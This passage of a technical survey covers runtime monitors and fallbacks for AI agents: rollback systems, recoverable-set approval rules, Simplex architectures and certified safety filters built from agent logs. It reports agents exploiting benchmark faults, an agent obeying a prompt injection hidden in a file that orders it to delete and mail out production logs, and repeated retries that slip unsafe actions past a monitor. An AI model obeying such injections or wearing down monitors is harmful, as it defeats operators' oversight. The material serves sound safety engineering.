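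Steps should be undone in reverse order because later ones often depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent opens an account for a project, moves $5,000 into it and schedules a payment from it. To undo this, the system cancels the payment, moves the money back and then closes the account. If it tried to close the account first, the bank would refuse, or would close it with the money inside. The algorithm printed in *Revisable by Design* compensates from the earliest step to the latest, so anyone who implements it for dependent steps should reverse the loop.

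### Commit or revert

STRATUS groups an agent's actions into transactions, a database term for a set of changes that either all stand or all disappear. The agent's job is to repair a failing cloud service, and the danger is that it makes the failure worse. Chen and colleagues measure how bad things are with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

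where the weights are positive and a total outage counts as infinite. Each repair then goes as follows:

1. The system gives one agent the exclusive right to make changes and records the current state.
2. The agent runs its plan, which may contain at most 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stand. Otherwise a separate undo agent works back through a stack of recorded changes, last one first.

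In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty software image, and the severity score rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. STRATUS undoes the repair, which returns the score to 15. In another example, the score rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair.

Severity between transactions never exceeds its initial value b. The proof is by induction. If a transaction starts at or below b, it either ends no higher than it started or returns to its starting state, so the next one also starts at or below b.

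This guarantee depends on the undo being exact, which the proof assumes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains hard for some application data and for interactions with outside systems. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. The paper calls those intermediate states hidden because no other agent sees them, but customers might notice their effects. One of the paper's sample plans, for example, shuts down every copy of a service before patching it. The score could also miss some damage. If a change corrupted customer records without raising an alert, STRATUS would not undo it.

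STRATUS, running on GPT-4o, solved 9 of 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, and the best competing agent solved 6. STRATUS solved 2 when it had only one attempt per problem, and 3 when it could retry but not undo the failed attempt. The sample is small, but the gap between 3 and 9 suggests that retrying helped mainly because each attempt began from a clean state. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but that result is weaker evidence because in eight problems it exploited simulated faults that vanished when it restarted the failing component.

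### Finding the way back before approval

STRATUS tests a plan by running it, whereas POLAR, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), looks for a way to undo each call before letting the agent make it. A person first records whether and how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five categories: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under a stated condition, a compensation with some loss, the permanent use of something, and an external side effect. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks these entries against the current data and tries to assemble a sequence of undo steps.

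Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the last two possibilities score 0. The sequence is as good as its weakest step:

score of the sequence = minimum of the step scores.

POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80. A sequence with steps scoring 1, 0.855 and 0.81 passes, but adding one irreversible step lowers the sequence's score to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. For the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. Results for the shop were mostly worse, probably because POLAR kept blocking returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

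A further experiment casts doubt on whether the search for undo steps helped at all. The researchers removed every entry except exact inverses. The airline's tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR then blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. It still did as well as the full version, with a gain of 0.087 against 0.080 in the same set of experiments. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that POLAR never runs its undo sequences to see if they work.

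Taking the minimum also misses effects that add up across steps. Fifty cancellations with a small fee each score the same as one, and the score would have missed the problem in the database migration for the same reason. POLAR checks at the right moment, but a check for deadlines or costs would have to add up the effects of all the steps.

### When the undo fails

An oversight system can't undo an action correctly if it doesn't know whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem by letting a simulated service carry out a request and then dropping the confirmation. Without this fault, two small language models completed 83.5% of runs. With it, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the request duplicated its effect, such as charging a customer twice, in 53.3% of trials.

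The best remedy was a unique label on each request, which lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three services that supported these labels, the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything, but most services in the test did not support them. Undoing an action is also risky when it is unclear whether the action happened, because refunding a payment that never went out loses money. The oversight system should check with the service what happened before it undoes anything.

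Compensation is an action, so it can fail in the same ways as other actions. A refund request can time out, or an airline can refuse a cancellation. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as a failure point but did not test it. At a minimum, each compensation needs a label that makes it safe to repeat, and a person to take over if it keeps failing.

Undo time also grows with the amount of work done, as it did in the migration. STRATUS's limit of 20 commands per transaction keeps each undo short, but a transaction can't be undone automatically once it commits. Restoring a snapshot can scale better. AgentRewind compares the current directory with the saved one and changes only the files that differ, so a file the agent edited fifty times needs restoring only once.

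Restoring an earlier state can also cause new problems. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that an agent rarely words a request identically the second time, so after a restore the server may process a repeated payment as a new one. A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used up. The record of approvals and irreversible effects must therefore be stored outside anything the rollback restores.

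Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found some form of rollback in only 27, fewer than for any other capability they tracked. Fewer still cover undoing effects on the outside world, because the 27 also include works on restoring an agent's memory and reversing a half-finished task, both of which are more common. The survey counts research papers, so it doesn't show how many companies have built rollback without publishing it. Published evidence from real use is also thin. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the wider literature, found that support for rollback and similar safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

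### Checking the undo path before each action

The practical rule is to approve an action only if the undo path will still exist afterward. The ninth step of the migration and the deletion at PocketOS would both have failed this test.

An agent's action can easily destroy the means of recovery, as one task in the AgentRewind tests shows. Zhuang and colleagues asked an agent to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and to recover other developers' work from deleted branches. Removing the passwords permanently requires purging old data that no branch points to, which includes the lost work. Both jobs succeed if the agent puts the work back on a branch before purging, but purging first destroys the work. A monitor therefore can't judge whether the purge is safe by looking only at the command, because that depends on what the agent did before it.

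Before approving a change, a monitor can check four things:

1. The snapshot is complete, and a trial restore from it has worked.
2. The action can't reach the snapshot, or the credentials, disk space and software that the undo needs.
3. If the action stops halfway or its confirmation gets lost, the monitor can find out what happened.
4. The whole undo, including the part this action adds, fits into the time that will be left when the action ends.

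If one of these fails, the monitor can hold the action in a buffer, ask for a recoverable version of it, or refuse it. Some actions will never pass. A company has to pay its suppliers, for example, but it can't reverse a settled payment on request. The monitor has to check such actions before they happen, and the fallback has to work even after they have been taken.

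## The approval rule that preserves a fallback when disturbances are bounded

A designer can write an exact rule that requires every action to leave a fallback available, and can prove that under five conditions following the rule always preserves the fallback. The proof requires disturbances to be bounded. For example, a step may run late, but never by more than a known amount.

Call the current state x, the proposed action a and the disturbance w. The monitor doesn't know w in advance, but it knows the set W of all disturbances that can occur. Write f(x, a, w) for the state that follows and R for the recoverable set. The rule is then:

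approve a if f(x, a, w) lies in R for every w in W; otherwise run the fallback.

The check uses the recoverable set, not the larger set of states in which the system hasn't failed yet. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), confusing the two is a common error, and a monitor that reacts only in an unrecoverable state will always react too late.

### The migration with a delay of up to 5 minutes

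In the database migration, every duration was exact. Now suppose that delays during the window can add up to as much as 5 minutes, and that they can hit the conversion, the rollback or both. After k steps, with m minutes left and d minutes of delay still possible, the rollback is certain to fit if m ≥ 3k + d. The time to spare is therefore

m − 3k − d,

which starts at 60 − 0 − 5 = 55 minutes. Each step still uses up seven minutes of it. A delay uses up none, because every minute of delay that happens is a minute that can no longer happen later. Since 55/7 is about 7.9, the monitor can approve seven steps, one fewer than before.

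After seven steps without a delay, 32 minutes are left and a rollback would take 21. An eighth step would leave 28 minutes for a 24-minute rollback, and a 5-minute delay would then make it finish a minute late. The monitor therefore refuses the step and starts the rollback, although on most nights the eighth step would have done no harm.

The number of steps the monitor approves depends on what the bound covers. If every conversion step could run 5 minutes late but the rollback always ran on time, the monitor would approve seven steps on a night without delays and five if every step was late.

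### Why the monitor never loses the fallback

The proof needs these conditions:

1. The system starts in R.
2. R contains no failures, and from any state in R the fallback keeps the system in R, whichever disturbance in W occurs.
3. Every real disturbance belongs to W.
4. The monitor knows the true state.
5. The monitor decides before the system moves on.

Suppose the system is in R at some step. If the monitor approves the agent's action, it has checked that action against every disturbance in W, including the one that occurs, so the next state is in R. If the monitor doesn't approve the action, it runs the fallback, which also keeps the system in R. Since the system starts in R, it always stays there, so it never fails and the fallback would work at every step.

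The proof doesn't depend on how good the agent is, so a company can replace the agent's model without redoing the proof, provided the agent can act only through the monitor. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this requirement the no-bypass rule in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*.

Dropping any of the five conditions breaks the proof. If someone switches the monitor on after the ninth step of the original migration, it will have no safe fallback. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism that tries to steer the system back to where the filter works. This helps if the system can return after crossing a limit, but not if it crashes.

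The second condition is hard to establish, although it is easy to assume. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) uses "backup policy" only for a policy that is guaranteed to bring the system from a known set of states to a place where it can stay. It uses "fallback policy" for a candidate that only looks acceptable in a simulation of limited length. The driving software in *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies each recovery manoeuvre before using it, but if none passes, it brakes without running the same check. Braking is probably the best remaining choice, but the proof does not cover it.

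A badly chosen fallback can reduce the chance of recovery. *RESCUE* (2026) compared a scripted recovery with letting the robot continue, using robots that follow written instructions. With a deliberately weakened robot, the scripted recovery lowered the number of cases that met the recovery criterion from 50 to 43 out of 51, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 when the robot's movements were noisier.

If the disturbance bound is wrong, the monitor can follow its rule and still fail. For example, a 12-minute delay after the seventh step makes the rollback a minute late. Disturbances with no upper limit need a different kind of guarantee. A wrong state estimate causes a similar failure, because a monitor that missed one confirmation would mistake the eighth step for the seventh and approve it.

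Slow decisions also use up spare time. After seven steps, the migration has 6 minutes beyond what the rollback and a possible delay require, so a monitor that takes 7 minutes to decide may start the rollback too late. On robots, *RESCUE* found that alarms often came after the last state from which the robot could recover. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had any saved moment from which the robot met the recovery criterion when allowed to continue. In those 14, the last such moment typically came at step 44 of a possible 220, so an alarm halfway through the run would usually have been too late.

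### Computing the largest set that works

The proof works for any failure-free set that the fallback can keep the system inside. A larger set lets the monitor approve more actions. The largest such set is the viability kernel, for which the fallback is any action that keeps the system in the kernel.

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) describes the standard way to compute the set of states from which failure can be avoided indefinitely. The algorithm starts with every state that isn't a failure and removes each state from which no action leads to a state still in the set. Some remaining states may have depended on those just removed, so the algorithm repeats the check until a round removes nothing.

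Liniger and Lygeros use the discriminating kernel, a calculation in which the controller sees the current disturbance before it acts. A monitor has to approve a step before it knows how late the step will run, so it needs the stricter leadership kernel, which requires a single action that works against every disturbance.

A cart rolling towards a wall is an example small enough to work by hand. The cart fails only if it hits the wall. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, and it has between 0 and 3 free cells in front of it. At each step it can slow down by one, keep its speed or speed up by one, then it moves as many cells as its new speed. The floor is slippery, so a cart that is moving at the start or end of a step may slide one cell further.

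| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 1 | Removed in round 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Stays |

In round 1, a cart at speed 1 can brake to a stop but may slide one cell, so it needs one free cell. A cart at speed 2 can only brake to speed 1, so it moves one cell and may slide another, which means it needs two free cells. These requirements remove three states.

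Round 1 keeps the state where the cart has speed 2 and two free cells, because braking prevents an immediate crash. At worst, though, braking leaves the cart right in front of the wall at speed 1, and round 1 removed that state because the next slide could send the cart into the wall. Round 2 therefore removes the state with speed 2 and two free cells as well. Round 3 removes nothing, which leaves eight of the twelve states. On a dry floor, eleven would remain.

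The monitor can now use the table to approve or refuse actions. Suppose a cart at speed 1 has three free cells. If the agent proposes keeping that speed, the cart will end up with one or two free cells. Both states are in the kernel, so the monitor approves. If the agent proposes speeding up, the cart will end up at speed 2 with one free cell or none. The monitor refuses because the cart may no longer be able to stop, even though it won't have crashed yet. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the same trimming to pairs of states and actions, which directly produces a list of the actions a monitor may approve in each state.

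The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, four variables give 10,000 states and ten give 10 billion. Liniger and Lygeros described a miniature race car with only four variables, but they used grids of 65 million and 157 million points, and their longest calculation took about four and a half days.

They could do this work before the race. During the race, the kernel cut the median planning time from 44 milliseconds to about 1, because the planner could discard paths that led outside the kernel. The benefit for safety was less clear. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the car was off the track for 10 steps without a kernel and 0 to 6 steps with one. The remaining violations may come from the kernel's simplified model of the car, since the guarantee assumes that the model is exact.

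Grids also introduce rounding errors, because the real state usually lies between grid points. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a kernel computed on a finite grid may classify unsafe states as safe. Liniger and Lygeros treat the rounding error as an additional disturbance. Their method then errs on the cautious side, but a coarse grid counts as a large disturbance and leaves a much smaller kernel.

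### Following the last plan that worked

Model predictive control (MPC) can apply the same rule without computing the whole set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, propose a filter that searches at every step for a plan of N actions. The plan must keep every predicted state within its limits and end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Among such plans, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to what the agent proposed. If the agent's action can begin such a plan, it goes through unchanged.

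When the search finds no plan, the filter still has the previous one. Suppose that plan consisted of the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ and the filter has carried out a₀. If the model is exact, the system is now in the predicted state, so the remaining actions will keep it within every limit and bring it to the terminal set. The filter can take these actions one at a time while it searches for a new full-length plan. If it finishes the old plan without finding one, the system is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over. One safe plan at the start therefore guarantees a safe action at every later step.

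Fink's simulation stopped when the solver found no plan. This filter could have followed the rest of an earlier plan, which would have led somewhere safe because it had to end in the terminal set. Just storing Fink's original plans would not have helped, because they ended at the boundary with the vehicle still moving.

Disturbances push the system off the stored plan, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for the later parts of each plan. For a state i steps ahead, they tighten them by the fraction

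εᵢ = ε × (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)),

where ε sets the size of the tightening and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback corrects an error. In their example, ε is 0.02, ρ is 0.99 and a plan has 20 steps. The limits at the end of the plan are then about 38% tighter. With these values, a plan of 58 steps would have no room left at all, so planning further ahead can make it harder to find a plan that survives every disturbance.

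The example is a simulated pendulum that learns to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts and never broke a limit. Without the filter, the same learning method did break a limit. But Wabersich and Zeilinger chose ε and ρ by trying random samples, and their theorem guarantees safety, with a chosen probability, only if the model's error is small enough. The simulation therefore shows that the filter can work but does not prove that it keeps the pendulum safe.

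A simpler version may be enough for an agent that works with software. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy from the state that the proposed action would lead to, instead of searching for a plan. The migration monitor does this when it adds up how long the rollback would take after the next step.

### The Simplex architecture

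Engineers used this division of labour long before language-model agents existed. Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it is running. It has an unverified advanced controller that performs well, a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller stays in control as long as the baseline controller could still recover the system.

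The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It only had to determine that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and that this manoeuvre could prevent it, whatever the reason the pilot wasn't flying.

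The designer must decide how large a set of states the decision module should treat as recoverable. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that too large a set is unsafe and too small a set makes the module switch to the fallback early. They do most of the calculation at design time, so the module only has to select and combine results while the robot drives. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A guarantee depends on the worst case, which was under 10% of the time available.

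A complicated baseline controller can be difficult to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it. The baseline controller, which may contain errors, proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the agent's next action. The decision module checks whether the sequence would keep the system safe forever under every possible disturbance, and stores it only if it would. If a sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

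Their safety proof applies the induction above to stored sequences. The module starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one, so it always has a safe sequence to follow, even when a decision comes late. In one simulation, the module kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart as they crossed a circle. The neural networks flying the aircraft caused a collision when used without it.

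The sequence must end in something that stays safe forever. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land. Aircraft that can't hover can fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes, but only while their fuel lasts, so "forever" means long enough for help to arrive.

Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable actions, the baseline controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real controllers and modules will fall short of this, so some unnecessary interruptions are normal.

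### When the monitor can't tell which state it is in

Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what a monitor can do when it can't observe the state fully. Take two states that look similar, and an action that is safe in one but not in the other. Let α be the probability that the monitor approves the action in the unsafe case and β the probability that it refuses the action in the safe case. Let δ measure how well the available evidence separates the two, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the evidence always tells them apart. Then

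α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor approves the action with probability 1 − β in the safe case and α in the unsafe case. It decides on the evidence alone, so these probabilities can differ by at most δ. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the stated inequality.

Suppose a confirmation got lost in the migration, and the monitor can't tell whether six or seven steps have run. Another step is safe after six but not after seven. If the logs separate the two cases only weakly, with δ = 0.2, and the designer tolerates 1% wrong approvals, the monitor must refuse at least 79% of the harmless requests. It can refuse fewer at the same tolerance only if it gets better evidence, for example by querying the database to see which tables have already been converted.

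If better evidence isn't available, the monitor can approve only those actions that are safe in every state it hasn't ruled out. Call the set of those states C. The rule becomes:

approve a if f(x, a, w) lies in R for every x in C and every w in W; otherwise run the fallback.

In the example, the monitor assumes that seven steps have run. This keeps the guarantee, at the cost of an occasional unnecessary rollback.

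The set C has to contain the true state, and people can easily overestimate how often it does. Wan and colleagues describe 13 quantities, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain their true values at once only 51% of the time.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and the agent tries ten different ones, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After fifty attempts, the probability is 92%. This again assumes independent errors. The agent doesn't need to be hostile, since agents normally try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend computing the whole set of safe actions from the state estimate, without relying on anything the agent supplies. If this calculation is deterministic, then however many attempts the agent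 makes, the probability of a violation is at most the probability that C ever misses the true state plus the probability that the safety case for the fallback is wrong.

### A fallback that doesn't need the failed sensor

Uncertainty about the state can disable the fallback as well as the check. A rollback script that needs the number of steps to undo is useless if that number is lost. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the assumptions behind the fallback.

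In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone design a fallback that works without the perception system. They look for a recovery region, a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the system safe using only the sensors that still work. For a delivery drone, this could be the ground in an empty field, because the drone no longer needs a camera to avoid obstacles once it has landed.

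At every step, the controller plans both a normal course and a fallback course into a recovery region. The fallback may use only the reliable sensors, and both courses must begin with the same action. If an alarm reports at the next step that the camera has failed, the drone has already taken the first action of its fallback and can carry out the rest. The controller therefore doesn't need to make a new plan when it has the least information about its surroundings.

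In one simulation, the drone had to cross a road without landing on it, with safe ground on both sides. The controller kept the option of landing on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a safe plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller, which flew normally and looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed, came down on the road. Keeping a fallback therefore slowed the drone even when nothing was wrong, a drawback that testing the fallback alone would not reveal.

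Their proof requires bounded disturbances, a safe plan at the start and an alarm that never misses a perception failure. Since no real alarm is perfect, they set the alarm's threshold from recorded failures, which limits the probability of a miss if later conditions resemble the recordings. They tested this on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Its neural network had learned from images taken on clear mornings, and in an earlier demonstration the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs once rain began.

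Sinha and colleagues used 100 recorded runs to set the alarm and another 900 to test it. With the risk limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. But the system can't return to normal operation after an alarm, which is acceptable for an aircraft standing on a runway for a few minutes but less so for a service that has to keep running.

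### Safe actions that make the task impossible

The rule protects only against what the designer has defined as failure. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They fed it faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. Skipping a checkpoint doesn't cause a collision, so a Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults.

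| Monitor | Missions completed | Average uses of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving hazards only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Checks whether the mission is in trouble now | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicts whether the mission can still succeed | 73% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked the mission's current state detected faults, but it helped no more than having no monitor, because by then the mission was often beyond saving. Looking further ahead also reduced interruptions. When the last monitor in the table predicted four steps ahead instead of one, mission completion rose from 52% to 72% and fallback use fell from 16.8 to 5.2 times per run.

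The fallback started in all 30 runs that this monitor failed to save, but it was not enough. It slowed the car and kept it in its lane, but nobody had shown that this would keep the mission possible. In 24 of these runs, the car also broke the limits for safe driving. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback was too weak, which fits the numbers, although in 9 runs the monitor also detected the fault late or not at all.

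An override can make a task impossible to finish. A car that slows down for safety may miss a deadline, and a robot that puts down a mug may be unable to pick it up again. Designers could count an unfinished task as a failure, but the recoverable set would then shrink to the states from which the fallback can finish the task, and the fallback would have to be nearly as capable as the agent. That is worth the effort where an unfinished task does harm, as when an agent is restarting a water supply, but not in the migration, where a rollback loses only the night's work.

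## Computing the rule for tool-using agents from their logs

To apply the approval rule, a monitor needs information about which states can follow an action. The laws of motion provide this for a cart or an aircraft, but no such laws describe what happens when an agent calls a payment service or changes a file's permissions. Baheri and Wei instead compute a version of the rule from the logs that tool-using agents leave. Their filter keeps the probability of harm during a task below a ceiling that the designer chooses, such as 5%, but does not rule out harm.

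### Turning a transcript into a few facts

An agent's next move can depend on its whole transcript, which grows with every tool call. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts. Their file-system example uses four facts, which give at most 16 states: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already made a destructive call.

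The actions are types of tool call: read, write, delete, send, change permissions, and HALT. If the risk of a call depends on its arguments, the designer splits the type, for example into deleting in production and deleting elsewhere.

For each state and action, the designer then lists every state that could come next. The list doesn't need probabilities. If it includes states that can't come next, the filter becomes stricter than necessary, but if it omits one that can, the guarantee fails.

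### How much the logs leave open

The logs supply the probabilities. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one harmless and one harmful, and all 1,000 logged calls were harmless. The estimated probability of harm is zero, but the true probability could be a little higher. Baheri and Wei therefore surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains every set of probabilities within a certain distance of it. This distance, the radius, is

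radius = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^k − 2) × m / δ ) ),

where n is the number of logged results used for the pair, k is the number of possible outcomes, m is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the confidence sets misses the truth. With 1,000 results, 2 outcomes, 20 pairs and δ = 0.05,

radius = √( 0.002 × ln 800 ) ≈ 0.116.

The radius limits the total change across all outcomes. Moving some probability from "harmless" to "harmful" changes both entries by the same amount, so at most half the radius can move. The filter therefore treats this call as if it caused harm 5.8% of the time, although no one has observed it causing harm.

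The agent's past results also influence which calls it makes next, which can bias the logs. An agent that retries a tool until it succeeds and then never uses it again leaves records that always end in success. Baheri and Wei avoid this bias by fixing n for each pair before anyone looks at the logs, then using only the first n results. If a pair has fewer than n results, the filter treats its probabilities as completely unknown, so any harmful outcome on the pair's list counts as certain.

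### The worst case over several calls

The next calculation, called robust value iteration, works backwards from the end of the task. Let V₀ be 1 in a harmful state and 0 everywhere else. For a state that is neither harmful nor already halted, the highest risk of harm within k more calls is

Vₖ(state) = max over permitted calls of ( max over the confidence set of the expected Vₖ₋₁ at the next state ).

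The inner maximum uses the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with the logs, and the outer maximum uses the most dangerous call that the filter permits.

If the agent in the example can repeat its call as long as no harm has happened, the risk is 5.8% for one call, 5.8% + 94.2% × 5.8% ≈ 11.2% for two, and about 45% for ten. To keep the risk of ten calls under 5%, the designer would need about 128,000 logged results for this pair. These figures are high partly because the formula works for any set of counts. A bound made for the case of zero harmful results would put the risk at only about 0.6% per call at the same confidence.

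Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no agent behind the filter exceeds the computed risk. With δ = 0.05 and a 5% ceiling, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk per task is at most 5%. The result covers every agent because the calculation assumes the most dangerous permitted call at every step. It therefore still holds if the model changes, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

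### Searching for the least restrictive filter

The designer could meet any ceiling by permitting only HALT, so the hard part is forbidding as little as possible. Trying every combination of forbidden calls would take too long, so Baheri and Wei start with a filter that permits everything and forbid one call in one state at a time until the risk falls below the ceiling.

The order in which the algorithm removes calls matters because the easiest way to protect an agent is to trap it at the start. The algorithm weighs each reduction in risk against how often a competent agent would use the call. It makes the goal unreachable only if it has no other call to remove. On a grid with a dangerous block in the middle, it forbids steps into the block and leaves a path around it. The search finds an adequate filter, but not necessarily the best one. The designer can use the same logs to choose the filter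 and certify it, because the confidence sets describe the environment and hold for every filter at once.

### Testing the certificate

On the grid, Baheri and Wei know the true probabilities, so they can check the certificate exactly. The agent has 16 moves to cross a 7-by-7 grid, and each move has a 16% chance of slipping. Without a filter, the worst possible agent almost always ends up in the dangerous block. They used 12,000 logged runs to build a filter with a 10% ceiling. Its certificate was 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated this with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certificate.

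The certificate overstated the risk by a factor of eight, which limited the agent's choices somewhat. The filter forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used all the logged results.

The file-system test checked whether a filter can stop a hazard that is missing from its logs. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that always did the job properly. A simpler filter, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, gave unseen harm a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing. With this filter, an adversarial agent did harm every time. Another filter blocked every call with fewer than ten logged uses. It was safe, but it blocked 80.2% of the pairs. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2% and also prevented all harm.

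They then put seven agents behind the same filter for 150 runs each. One was the scripted agent and the other six were versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. In 39 of the 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the agents did harm in 0% to 84.7% of runs. With it, no agent did harm in any of the 1,050 runs.

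The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs when it had no filter. With the filter, it proposed the deletion in all 39 runs, and the filter blocked it each time. Its success rate was 55.3% with or without the filter. A model with 3 billion parameters succeeded more often with the filter, in 38.7% of runs, up from 3.3%. It tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and after a block it went back and got it. It could recover only because the filter let it try again and didn't halt it until the fourth refusal in a row.

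I think the zero is less of a statistical achievement than it appears. This filter's certificate was also zero, and any permitted route to harm on the designer's lists would have added some risk, so the blocked calls must have cut all or nearly all of the listed routes. The guarantee then follows from the lists and hardly depends on the logs, which makes the grid the better test of the statistics. Since Baheri and Wei wrote both the sandbox and the lists, the experiment also doesn't show how often an engineer would miss an outcome in a real system.

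### Facts that leave something out

The calculation assumes that the current facts and the proposed call contain everything relevant to what happens next. If two transcripts have the same facts but different risks, the certificate may be wrong.

Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous one. In the sandbox, the test found no problem with the full list of facts. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data failed. The test can show that a list of facts is inadequate but not that it is complete, because it can't detect dependence on anything before the previous state and doesn't cover calls missing from the logs.

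They also calculate the effect of a small violation. If the outcome probabilities for the same facts differ by at most η between transcripts, measured in the same way as the radius, the certified risk over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. With ten calls and η = 0.01, the limit on this increase is five percentage points, which would use up a whole 5% ceiling.

The state for the database migration must include both the number of completed steps and the minutes left. With 10 possible step counts and 61 possible values for the minutes, there are 610 combinations. The agent would never reach many of them, but each of the others needs its own logged results. Where the arithmetic is known, as it is here, the designer should write it into the list of outcomes and use the logs only for what is uncertain, such as delays.

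### A fallback that needs no evidence

The strongest assumption is that HALT always leads to a safe resting state. This is the only outcome listed for HALT, so there is nothing to estimate and its radius is zero. The filter permits HALT in every state and assigns it no risk. If the assumption is wrong, more logging cannot correct it, because the calculation uses no evidence about halting.

The assumption is harmless in the file system, but in the migration the calculation would count a halt after nine steps as a safe ending. Waiting causes a similar problem. A blocked proposal does not count as a step in the model and leaves the facts unchanged, so an agent could keep making forbidden proposals while the time for a rollback ran out.

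One fix is to count a state as harmful as soon as the fallback no longer works from it. The certificate then limits the probability of losing the fallback, which is the probabilistic version of staying in the recoverable set. In the migration, the ninth step would count as harm, and the filter would block it.

That repair still assumes that the fallback works whenever it fits. A designer who doubts this can treat the fallback as an ordinary call that may fail, and estimate its reliability from rehearsals. With the numbers used above, 1,000 rehearsals without a failure would still leave a charge of 5.8%, which exceeds a 5% ceiling before the agent has done anything. Reducing the charge to 5% would take about 1,340 rehearsals in every state where the fallback behaves differently. There may then be no filter that meets the ceiling.

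### Training the monitor and the fallback together

Pandya and colleagues take a different approach with ReGuard, a guardrail that learns its own fallback. They fine-tune a small language model to score each possible action by how close the system will come to failure if it takes that action and then does its best to recover. ReGuard uses these scores both to monitor the agent and to choose the fallback. It allows the agent's action if the score is positive, and otherwise takes the action with the highest score.

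ReGuard learns the scores by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, training moves the score towards

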